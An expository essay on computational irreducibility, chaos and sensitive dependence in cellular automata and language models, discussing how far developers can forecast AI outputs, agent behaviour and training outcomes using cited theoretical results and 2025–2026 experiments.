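Parts of rule 30 do have shortcuts. Along any diagonal parallel to the triangle's right edge, the colours repeat with a period that is a power of 2. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) reduces the eighth diagonal, counting the edge as the first, to three digit tests of the kind Lucas' theorem provides. This diagonal repeats every 32 rows, so its cell in row 1,000,004 has the same colour as its cell in row 4, which is black. This pocket of reducibility does not extend to the centre column, which crosses deeper and deeper diagonals as the triangle grows, and Nersissian proved that the periods of the diagonals increase without limit. The 54th diagonal repeats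 every 4,194,304 rows, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler.

Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible. He has tried to predict its centre column with neural networks and many statistical tests, without success. That is evidence of irreducibility, but people have wrongly ruled out shortcuts before. Until the 1990s they assumed that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them. His method still takes work that grows at least in proportion to n, so skipping the intermediate results does not necessarily save much effort.

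### What theorists have proved

Some speedups are always available, so a definition of irreducibility has to disregard them. Under any of the 256 rules, a cell's colour two rows down depends on five cells, so a program with a table of 2⁵ = 32 entries can skip every other row. With a table of about two million entries, it can jump ten rows at a time. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe the general result for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Any Turing machine can be replaced by another that does the same job faster by any chosen constant factor, apart from the time needed to read the input. The number of steps also depends on the computer's design. To check whether a word is a palindrome, a machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the word's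 length, while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to the length.

Irreducibility can only concern how the work grows as the question gets bigger. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for any single question with a finite answer, the fastest program simply prints the answer, although someone has to find the answer before writing that program. A question such as "will this agent delete the database tomorrow?" is therefore neither reducible nor irreducible on its own.

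The time hierarchy theorem is the main proof that some work cannot be skipped. Roughly, it says that computers with more time can solve problems that no program can solve in less. For example, a Turing machine can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in n². The proof adapts the argument that the halting problem is unsolvable. It uses a program D that takes the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for a limited time, and gives the opposite answer. A program that did D's job within the limit would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text, so no such program exists. D itself needs slightly more time than the limit because simulating another program adds some overhead.

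This is a result about the worst case. Every program faster than D must fail on some inputs, but it might be right on nearly all inputs. D was also constructed only to make other programs fail. The theorem gives no way to tell whether rule 30 or a particular AI system is hard in the same way.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the hierarchy theorem to show that no method can speed up a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n. A greater speed-up would apply to every program the machine runs, including those the theorem shows are already as fast as possible. This is the closest formal counterpart to Wolfram's argument that a computer has no general shortcut for a process as powerful as itself. But it only rules out a method that speeds up every program, so a universal machine can still run the shortcut for rule 90.

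One can prove more by considering only very small machines. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* examines all 4,096 Turing machines with two internal states and two symbols, and identifies eight functions that none of them can compute in fewer than about 2n² steps in the worst case, where n is the number of digits in the input. These results prove irreducibility, but only for machines of that size. Six machines with three states compute one of the eight functions slightly faster, and a big enough machine could store a table of answers for any finite number of cases.

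Rule 110 is the best understood of the complicated rules. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, explains how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row for it, with a central pattern between two repeating ones. Rule 110 is therefore universal, which means that for any computation, some starting row makes the rule carry it out. Wolfram noted when he announced his prizes that we can't infer anything from universality about a particular starting row, or about how long a given result takes to compute. For example, we can predict without running rule 110 that an all-white row stays white forever.

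*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) showed that rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the extra time grows no faster than some fixed power of the original time. Researchers had assumed that the slowdown was exponential. Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P, can therefore be turned into a question about the colour of a cell in rule 110. This makes predicting rule 110 P-complete, or as hard as anything in P.

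P-completeness limits how much a forecaster can gain by using many processors at once. The class NC contains the problems that a very large number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If predicting rule 110 were in NC, everything in P would be too. Most researchers believe that P and NC differ, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) assumes this, calling NC "TC". If they do differ, no such group of processors can predict rule 110 that quickly for every starting row. Neary and Woods's results do not rule out smaller savings, such as a parallel method that takes only the square root of the usual number of steps.

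Liu and colleagues go further, writing that because rule 110 is universal, finding a cell's colour requires simulating every step in sequence. Universality does not establish this, as the all-white row and the table that skips every other row show. Liu and colleagues are more careful in their list of limitations, where they note that their arguments concern the worst case, that a parallel method may cover most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

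### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye think Wolfram's informal definition is too strict if it requires a forecaster to go through exactly the system's own steps. For example, someone could run rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back at the end. This program never produces the automaton's own intermediate rows, but it isn't a shortcut, because it computes just as many rows.

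Their definition allows for such disguises. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. An enumerating machine computes f(1) through f(n) in order. An approximation of that machine produces a different sequence, r₁ to rₙ, from which a short calculation recovers the corresponding values of f. In the full definition, given in *Explaining Emergence* (2023), f is computationally irreducible if and only if every Turing machine that computes it first obtains rₙ through such an approximation and then converts rₙ into f(n). *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) says more simply that it is impossible to compute f(n) without following approximately the same path as someone who computes all the earlier values. Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its nth state can be faster than the simulation.

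Rule 90 fails the test because the digit comparison gives the value of a cell in row 1000 without producing anything like rows 1 to 999. Showing that rule 30 passes would require a proof about every program that could compute it, including those nobody has thought of. *Explaining Emergence* therefore describes its examples only as candidates. Someone assessing an AI system can likewise refute a claim of irreducibility by finding a shortcut, but can hardly ever confirm the claim.

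### What an irreducible system would leave predictable

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers the possible meanings of irreducibility in turn and argues that proving a system irreducible would guarantee unpredictability only under extreme standards: for all inputs, over unlimited time, or to perfect precision.

If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for all inputs. Several methods together might still cover a broad range of inputs.

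If computational irreducibility means that no formula gives the answer directly, a simple example shows why it is difficult to check. A population starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two in each generation, and none dies. Three algorithms find the number of bacteria after n generations.

| Algorithm | Method | Work grows like | Work for 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Add one for each bacterium present, in every generation | 2ⁿ | 1,048,575 additions |
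| B | Double the total once per generation | n | 20 doublings |
| C | Compute 2ⁿ directly by repeated squaring | log n | About 5 multiplications |

Only algorithm C skips the intermediate generations, but even without C, someone using B could predict A's result long before A finished. So the lack of a formula does not make A's result unpredictable.

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition avoids this problem because it requires that no other method has a lower order of growth. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that the order of growth determines which method is faster only in the long run. A wasteful version of B could do the same job with many extra operations. Its work would grow no faster than B's, but B would always finish first and so could predict it. Even A beats the wasteful version for fewer than ten generations, although A is far too slow for large numbers of generations. A process that is irreducible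 in the limit may therefore be predictable over the period that matters to its users.

The last way to avoid the full computation is to accept an approximate answer. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes a figure of 10⁶² centuries for the time an imaginary being would need to find the exact shortest route through 100 towns, even if it used every atom in the universe as a processor. But computer scientists have fast methods that find acceptably short routes. Researchers have likewise found simpler descriptions of some complicated automata by coarse-graining them, which means merging neighbouring cells into blocks.

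Irreducibility therefore doesn't imply unpredictability, but to predict a system, someone still has to find an approximate method or show that the inputs of interest are among the easy ones. An approximation isn't always enough. If an AI agent writes a command that deletes files, one wrong character can change which files it deletes, so a forecast that gets most of the characters right may still be wrong about which files will be deleted.

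### One forward pass and many

A language model's forward pass has a fixed depth. GPT-2 sends its data through 12 blocks of calculation, and GPT-3, the network behind the first ChatGPT, sends its data through 96. A longer text adds work to each block but does not add blocks, and much of the work within a block can happen at the same time.

Theorists place such a pass in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, if the circuits' size grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The circuits use simple logic gates and gates that output the value most of their inputs have. Liu and colleagues summarise earlier proofs that transformers, the kind of network in most language models, belong in TC⁰ if their depth and numerical precision are fixed. If TC and P differ, one pass cannot solve every case of a problem such as predicting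 rule 110, because the necessary chain of dependent steps grows with the problem while the number of blocks stays fixed.

This is the formal background to Wolfram's concession that a single pass is too shallow to be irreducible. In an essay on how ChatGPT works, Wolfram (2023) also suggests that training pushes networks away from irreducibility. Training works by finding regularities, and an irreducible process has few, so he expects a trade-off between how well people can train a system and how fully it uses its computational power. His argument is informal, but it is consistent with the failure of his own neural networks on rule 30.

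A shallow computation can still take a lot of arithmetic. A forward pass in GPT-3 uses 175 billion parameters, and its fixed depth doesn't provide a way to get exactly the same numbers with less computation. But the fixed depth keeps the chain of steps short, so anyone with the model and the text can get the result almost at once.

Autoregressive generation removes the limit on depth. A model with 96 blocks that writes 10,000 tokens passes its data through 960,000 blocks in sequence. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer used this way can go beyond TC⁰ and solve problems that need long chains of steps. This fits Wolfram's suspicion about ChatGPT, which he imagined imitating a Turing machine by writing out the successive states of its tape. He also presumed that nearly all of ChatGPT's work was shallow, but that was in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at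 length before answering, so the presumption needs checking again for newer systems. Tools remove the limit more directly, because a model that can write and run a program can start any computation that fits on its computer.

But a system can take more steps than its result requires. Liu and colleagues proved this for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. Even with infinitely many denoising steps, a diffusion model built around a TC⁰ network can solve only problems in TC⁰. So neither a long run nor a complicated pattern proves that a system is irreducible.

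Suppose a user asks an agent that can run code for the colour of the two-billionth cell in rule 30's centre column. If rule 30 is irreducible, nobody can find the right answer much faster than the agent's program does. If the user asks for one of the first billion cells instead, anyone can look it up, because Wolfram has published them. In both cases it is easy to predict that a working agent will reply "black" or "white".

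### Guessing a model's tokens in advance

Engineers use a partial shortcut for text generation called speculative decoding. A large model is slow partly because each forward pass yields only one new token. To speed it up, a small, fast model first drafts the next few tokens, perhaps four. The large model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, which gives its probabilities at every position. The program keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the large model's token, replaces that one with the large model's token, and repeats the process from there. If the program always picks the most likely token, the text is the same as the large model would have produced alone, apart from differences caused by rounding errors.

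Suppose that each drafted token matches with probability a, independently of the others. With drafts of four tokens, the average number of tokens gained per pass of the large model is

1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

With a = 0.8, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The gain is possible only because a much smaller computation often produces the same token as the large one. In this sense, much of a large model's output is reducible.

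The shortcut works only over short stretches, however. With the same a, the small model would get 100 tokens in a row right without corrections about twice in ten billion attempts. It keeps matching the large model only because the large model corrects it every few tokens. The large model also still has to process every token, so speculative decoding mainly reduces waiting time, not total work. The match rate depends on the two models and on the text, and is likely to be higher for routine phrases than for the result of a difficult calculation. A match rate cited as evidence about a particular system should therefore be measured on the kind of text that system produces.

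### Running a copy first

Irreducibility limits how much faster than the process itself anyone can compute its outcome, but they can still run the process. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes three ways to follow an irreducible process: watch the system itself, build a physical replica, or simulate it on a computer. Nobody can build a replica of the weather, and simulations of it are only approximate, but AI developers can run an exact copy of their system. Given the same input and the same random draws, or with the random draws switched off, the copy should do what the original will do, as long as the hardware and software round numbers in the same way.

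The copy does not have to be faster than the original, because developers can hold back the original's output. When an agent writes an email, the software around it can hold the message in a queue until a person or another program has checked it. Even if no one could have shortened the process that produced the email, the checker can read its exact contents before it has any effect. Checking delays the output, which is acceptable for an email but perhaps not for a car's brakes.

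The copy lacks the future inputs. When an agent books a trip, what it does next depends on how the airline's website and the traveller respond. If there were only two possible responses at each point, developers could test every sequence of ten exchanges by running the copy 1,024 times. Fifty exchanges would take more than 10¹⁵ runs, and real websites and people can respond in far more than two ways.

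This difficulty would remain even if the agent were completely reducible. Someone with a perfect formula for its behaviour would still have to put the airline's responses into it, and would not know them yet. The difficulty comes from not knowing enough about the agent's surroundings, so a proof that the agent itself is irreducible would add little to it.

How far ahead developers can forecast with a copy therefore depends on how often new information arrives. If an agent spends an hour working on files it already has, with no outside connection, its developers can rehearse the whole hour. If it reads a live web page every few seconds, they can rehearse its behaviour exactly only until the next page loads. After that, they have to use inputs that resemble the real ones, which is informative only if similar inputs lead to similar behaviour.

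## Measuring sensitive dependence in a language model's output

Developers can test whether similar inputs lead to similar behaviour by running the same model twice, with a tiny change in the second run, and checking whether the outputs drift apart. Lorenz did this by accident with his weather model. The runs take little compute, but the results are hard to interpret because there is no agreed measure of how different two texts are.

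### Running the model in pairs

A careful measurement has six steps.

1. Fix the model, the prompt and the way the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the simplest choice. If the program draws tokens at random, both runs need the same random numbers at each step, or they will separate even if the model is not sensitive at all.
2. Run the unchanged prompt twice and check that the outputs match exactly. If they don't, the hardware is already adding a perturbation of its own.
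3. Change something small, such as one word of the prompt. Researchers often change numbers inside the model instead. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a nudge to those numbers can be far smaller than any change of wording.
4. Run the changed version and record its distance from the original at every token.
5. Plot the logarithm of the distance against the number of tokens. If the difference grows exponentially, the plot rises in a straight line until the runs are as far apart as they can get. The slope of that line estimates the Lyapunov exponent.
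6. Repeat with other prompts, and with nudges of other sizes and directions. A true exponent stays the same when the nudge gets smaller.

The last step catches a common error, which is mistaking the effect of rounding for rapid growth. Rounding keeps two runs from staying closer together than a certain distance, so if they start closer than that, they separate at once. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) reports spurious positive exponents of this kind from early runs that used lower precision for one calculation than for the rest, on models with about 70 billion parameters.

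### Getting the same answer twice

Most commercial services fail the check in step 2, even with greedy decoding. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it combines the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, attributes varying answers to the same prompt mainly to changes in batch size. A service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up long sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that nearly all services give varying answers because their load varies. The answer one person gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using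 the service at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the fact that GPUs do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. The paper shows that this is not the main cause, since repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit every time.

A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. The blogger msuiche writes in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* that the answers agreed for their first 102 tokens.

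Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant computation, in which the GPU splits each sum the same way whatever the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that involve long sums, including normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. SGLang, a program for running language models, now builds on that work. The rewritten operations are somewhat slower, but with them all 1,000 runs gave the same answer.

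Deterministic inference lets developers replay an incident exactly or compare two prompts without noise, but it does not make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Lorenz's weather model was sensitive even though his computer was repeatable. A user who rewords a request changes the input, and repeatable arithmetic does not limit how much the answer changes as a result. Jones adds that batch-invariant computation does not remove other small differences, such as those between two GPUs.

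### Rounding errors in a single forward pass

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) tested how tiny changes to a prompt's embedding affect the result of one forward pass. They used prompts from two datasets, TruthfulQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, which contains harmful requests. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 prompts from each dataset and GPT-OSS-20B ten from each. For each prompt, they moved the embedding in a series of minute steps and recorded the model's final internal state, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. They measured instability as the change in this state divided by the size of the step.

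| Model and dataset | Median instability | Mean instability | Largest drift of the state | Average lead of the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.54 |

The median is zero because most steps change nothing. A computer can store only certain numbers, and a step smaller than the gap between them is rounded away. When a step survives rounding, the early layers amplify it in what the paper calls an avalanche. Dividing the resulting change by the tiny step size gives an instability in the millions.

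The jumps were small. The last column gives the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens, and in three of the four rows that gap stayed the same to four decimal places at every step. A gap of 0.62 makes the top token nearly twice as likely as the runner-up. On a typical prompt, greedy decoding would therefore have picked the same token throughout.

Rounding matters when two tokens nearly tie. Islam and colleagues altered the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. They then applied a fine grid of changes, none larger than 10⁻⁸ along either axis, and recorded which token scored highest at each point. The top token differed between about 16 per cent of neighbouring points, and the map of top tokens had roughly 800 separate patches. Because the researchers created the tie deliberately, the 16 per cent figure does not measure how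 often ordinary text comes so close to one.

Larger nudges had more regular effects. At a size of 0.1, the response depended on the direction of the nudge much as calculus predicts. With coarser 16-bit arithmetic, the effects were erratic even for larger nudges, while with 64-bit arithmetic they were erratic only for smaller ones. The average response was predictable even where single responses were erratic. A single measurement of the model's sensitivity in one direction was above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615, but the average over 100 slightly different nudges was close to 600.

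Islam and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so the difference soon has to stop growing within it. Chaos would require the difference to keep growing from token to token, and testing for that requires whole texts.

### From a hidden difference to a different text

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) generated pairs of whole texts with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons step by step. They shifted the embedding of each prompt in a random direction, by between 0.00025 and 0.0005, and generated text from both versions with greedy decoding.

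About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens and differed only in their internal states, and this difference sometimes shrank. Once they chose different tokens, each run had a different text to continue, and the distance between them jumped and soon reached its maximum. The thousand answers in the Thinking Machines test, which were identical for 102 tokens and then differed, seem to show the same pattern in a much larger model.

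Jaca and colleagues also calculated how each part of the network affects a small difference. Attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, can enlarge the difference, and so can the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Normalisation rescales the internal state to a standard size and damps the difference. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, carry the difference forward. Overall, the difference grew in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones, where the model selects its next token. In the middle layers, doubling the initial nudge doubled the resulting difference. These results held in a second model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

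The researchers fitted exponential growth to the distances between texts, but the fit was generally poor, and they concluded that they could not estimate a reliable overall exponent. Several features of language models make the exponent hard to estimate.

Tokens are discrete, so the difference between two texts is exactly zero until the first token that differs, and then jumps. For the same pair of runs, a fit can give a negative exponent if it stops before the jump and a positive one if it includes it. Jaca and colleagues therefore also count the tokens before the first difference, which they call the first-divergence time.

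A language model's context also grows as it generates text. In Lorenz's equations, three numbers describe the whole state at every moment, and an initial error affects the future only through them. A language model uses its prompt again for each new token, so a small change to the prompt affects every step directly. Jaca and colleagues showed how much this matters by limiting the model to a window of recent tokens. With very short windows of more than one token, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often agreed until the altered prompt had left the window, and after that they could never diverge because the text in the window was identical. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged, but later than with very short windows.

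Many answers end after a few hundred tokens, and the distance between two texts levels off soon after the first token that differs, which leaves few points for fitting a line.

Finally, the result depends on how one measures distance. If one run writes "The answer is 12" and the other "So the answer is 12", every word counts as different in a position-by-position comparison. Other measures align the texts first, or compare the meanings of whole sentences. Jaca and colleagues tried five measures. Some showed an abrupt jump at the first different token, while others showed a more gradual separation. Comparing sentences by meaning smoothed the jump further.

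### Is text generation chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models show "hallmark signatures of chaos". They cite evidence that nearby runs separate, that the internal states stay within bounds, and that those states recur in patterns resembling the Lorenz system's. Their experiment is good evidence of sensitive dependence, but they could not establish that the separation grows exponentially, which chaos also requires.

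A jump does not require exponential growth. If two cars drive side by side towards a junction where the left lane leads to Leeds and the right lane to London, they will end up far apart, although the gap between them did not grow before the junction. Near ties between tokens could act as such junctions. If a given nudge has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each token, half of all pairs will have separated after 69 tokens, even without chaos.

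The two explanations predict different results for smaller nudges. If near ties are responsible, a nudge ten times smaller should flip a token about a tenth as often, so the first difference should come about ten times later. If the hidden difference grows exponentially, the same reduction only delays the first difference by a fixed number of tokens. To test whether a particular model is chaotic, a researcher can therefore plot the number of tokens before the first difference against the size of the nudge, as long as the nudge stays well above the level of rounding errors.

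Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and states that nobody has measured this exponent for language models as they generate text. A table in the review lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Both statements can be true because researchers have observed that texts separate but have not found a reliable rate for ordinary generation. Farid also warns that the usual theorems about attractors do not apply directly, because the state of a text generator is its whole context, which gets longer with every token and never returns to an earlier value. He lists measuring the exponent as an open problem and thinks it is feasible for models the size of GPT-2. The exponent would show how quickly an early mistake grows as a model continues from its own output.

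### A simplified loop with measurable chaos

Jones avoided both the discrete tokens and the growing context by studying a different loop. Instead of adding one chosen token to the text, the program averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average back. If the model gives "is" a probability of 60 per cent and "was" 40 per cent, the next input is a point between the two embeddings, a little closer to "is". Each average replaces the previous one after a fixed prompt, so the state always has the same size, 896 numbers in the smallest model. One step of the loop is

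x → Σ pₜ(x)·eₜ

where eₜ is the embedding of token t, pₜ(x) is the probability that the model gives it after the prompt and the input x, and the sum runs over all tokens.

This loop changes smoothly with its input, so Jones could calculate how much one step stretches a small difference. The derivative is the product of three factors:

- 1/T, where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more concentrated when it is low;
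- the covariance of the token embeddings, which is large when several quite different tokens compete and nearly zero when one dominates;
- the sensitivity of the network's final internal state to its input.

At very high temperatures, the first factor is so small that all differences shrink. At very low temperatures, a single token usually dominates and the second factor vanishes. Jones found chaos between these extremes, where tokens compete. This fits Islam and colleagues' finding that rounding matters when tokens are nearly tied.

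Jones measured each exponent by running the loop alongside a copy that started a millionth away, and resetting the copy to that distance after every step so that the difference stayed small. He discarded the first 300 steps and averaged the growth over the next 300. He counted a loop as chaotic if its exponent was above 0.001 and it did not repeat with any period up to 32 steps. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. Jones could also move loops in and out of chaos by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state. In Llama-3.3-70B, 20.8 per cent of the combinations of temperature and steering in one region were chaotic. Such percentages depend on the region, which Jones chose after looking at earlier scans.

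Even here, a short run could make a loop look chaotic when it would later repeat. Jones followed a random sample of 192 loops labelled chaotic in one region for 100,000 steps, and 49 of them settled into a repeating cycle, some only after tens of thousands of steps.

In the clearest demonstration, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice each in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only which calculations the GPU grouped together. The most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. When he kept the grouping the same, all the runs matched to the last bit. Feedback makes a rounding error grow in a chaotic loop and usually shrinks it in a periodic one. The contrast disappears in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in deployed models, where nearly all the runs, including the periodic ones, separated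 within a step or two.

These exponents describe a simplified loop, and Jones says that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system. The exponents show that a trained language model can be part of a chaotic loop, but not that a chatbot is chaotic.

### A prediction horizon of 400 steps

One of Jones's loops shows what such an exponent means for forecasting. Its exponent is 0.091 per step, so errors double about every eight steps. In 64-bit arithmetic a rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶ of the number itself. By the formula for the prediction horizon, it reaches order one after

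t ≈ ln(10¹⁶) / 0.091 ≈ 36.8 / 0.091 ≈ 405 steps

Arithmetic a thousand times more precise would add only 76 steps. The largest exponent Jones found in the scan of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.64, which gives a horizon of 58 steps.

Yet the text of the first loop is easy to forecast. If one prints the most likely token at each step, the same seven tokens repeat in the same order for all 2,000 steps that Jones recorded. The probabilities behind them are chaotic. At one position in the cycle, the most likely token's probability varies between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating, but that token always remains the most likely. Because the state stays within seven narrow groups, one for each token, the error stops growing somewhat before it reaches order one. A forecast of the exact probabilities would fail within about 400 steps, but the text could still be forecast correctly at step 2,000.

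Jones found 182 chaotic loops along one line of settings, and 65 of them produced text that repeated exactly. Picking the most likely token is a kind of coarse-graining that can hide chaos completely. A positive exponent for a model's internal state therefore does not show that its output is unpredictable.

### Do diverging texts behave differently?

For control, a difference in what two runs do matters more than a difference in their wording. One answer may begin "Sure, let's work this out" and the other "We start with the total", and both may end with 12. To detect a difference in behavior, someone has to grade both texts in each pair, for example as right or wrong, or as harmful or harmless.

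Jones measured sensitive dependence in models' arithmetic. He gave several models 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and changed only the batch layout.

| Model and method | Correct answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy decoding | 89% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, feeding back averaged embeddings | 22–30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, random draws | 74–90% | 10.2% |
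| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random draws | 74–90% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B, random draws | 74–90% | 19.9% |

(The range in the last three rows covers all three models.)

With greedy decoding, the batch layout changed the final answer to only about six of the 256 problems. With the method that feeds back averages, it changed 21 per cent of the answers, but only 6.2 per cent of the problems switched between right and wrong. This method rarely got the answer right, and most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

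The bottom three rows look worse because some runs were cut off. Jones limited these reasoning models to 1,536 steps of thinking and 256 tokens of answer, and all 132 changed answers were to problems on which at least one of the two runs had hit a limit. In the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits, no answer changed, so runs could differ in their reasoning and still reach the same result. With a limit of 4,096 steps, the first of the three models still changed 17.2 per cent of its answers to 128 problems, though Jones had also altered other settings.

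He also checked whether chaos was associated with mistakes. On 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its simplified loop chaotic. The gap disappeared when he controlled for the difficulty of each multiplication. Harder problems apparently leave more tokens in competition, which produces both the chaos and the errors.

Changes to the input can affect graded results more than rounding does. Islam and colleagues cite one study in which giving the model a persona turned 13.78 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones, and another in which changes of about 0.001 to the embeddings altered the diagnosis in 12.4 per cent of clinical cases. These studies used different models and tasks from Jones's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They show that a small change to the input can alter a decision as well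 as its wording, and deterministic inference would not have prevented these effects.

None of the four studies from 2026 graded harmful behaviour. Islam and colleagues used harmful requests, but they measured the model's internal states rather than whether it refused. Maths problems may be a poor guide to harmful behaviour, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, whereas an agent that deletes a file at step 30 does not end up with the same result as one that keeps it.

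A developer can use the same paired runs to check whether the same prompts produce harmful answers after rewording. Suppose 1,000 prompts produce 20 harmful answers, and slightly reworded versions of them also produce 20. The rate is 2 per cent both times. If the same 20 prompts produce the harmful answers both times, a harmless answer to one prompt is good evidence about its close variants, and the developer can look for what the 20 have in common. If the two sets of 20 do not overlap, a harmless answer is almost no evidence about the next rewording, and the developer has to rely on the overall rate or on limits that hold whatever the model writes.

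## Checking sensitivity in training and among interacting agents

Claims about the long-run behaviour of AI cover more than single answers, because developers keep training new models and agents working for different people may respond to one another for days. Small differences could grow in these slower processes even if they never grew within one text.

### Why training can oscillate

Training moves a model's parameters step by step in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, a method called gradient descent. How far they move depends on the step size η. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, one step changes the distance q from the bottom as follows:

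q → (1 − ηλ)·q

If ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the bottom. If it is 1.5, each step overshoots and lands half as far away on the other side. If it is above 2, each step lands farther away than the last.

Most losses are not quadratic, so overshooting the minimum does not always make the parameters diverge. Farid studies the loss (q² − 1)²/4, which has two minima. When ηλ passes 2, q begins to alternate between two values. It cycles through four values from about ηλ = 2.48 and through eight near 2.58. From about 2.62, Farid found no cycle of up to 64 steps. May's logistic map becomes chaotic through the same kind of period doubling.

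Farid then trained a single-block transformer with 56 step sizes and three random seeds, numbers that fix a run's initial parameters and data. Every step used all the data, so any irregularity came from gradient descent itself. For each seed, training worked with 48 of the step sizes, but the loss never settled completely. With small steps, it alternated up and down around a slowly falling trend. With larger steps, the fluctuations grew and became less regular, and with the largest, training failed.

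Any chaos was weak. Farid estimated that a small difference between two runs changed by a factor of between 0.9998 and 1.019 every two steps. Even at the upper end, the difference would take about 74 steps to double. One likely reason is that the oscillation pushes the parameters towards places where the loss curves less, which brings ηλ back towards 2.

Sensitivity can be stronger in simpler problems. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, where a program looks for matrices whose product matches a target, step sizes near a critical value make the outcome unpredictable. An infinitesimal change in the starting point can lead to a very different solution, though it may fit equally well.

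### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity in ordinary training. They trained a small image-recognition network, copied it at a chosen moment and changed the copy slightly. They then trained both versions on the same data in the same order. To compare the finished networks, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. If a blend has a much higher loss than either network, the two have reached separate solutions.

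Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce separate solutions. The same small changes had much less effect after the first 0.5 per cent of training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, had any effect. Reordering the neurons to match did not make blends of the networks work better, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

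However, the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially, so the experiment shows sensitive dependence without one of the marks of chaos. The networks also reached similar accuracy, so typical outcomes stayed much the same. Later training is not always so stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned language models for new tasks, longer pretraining sometimes made the result more sensitive to small changes.

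### How much do finished models differ?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Runs with nearly the same accuracy could still get different questions right, because agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

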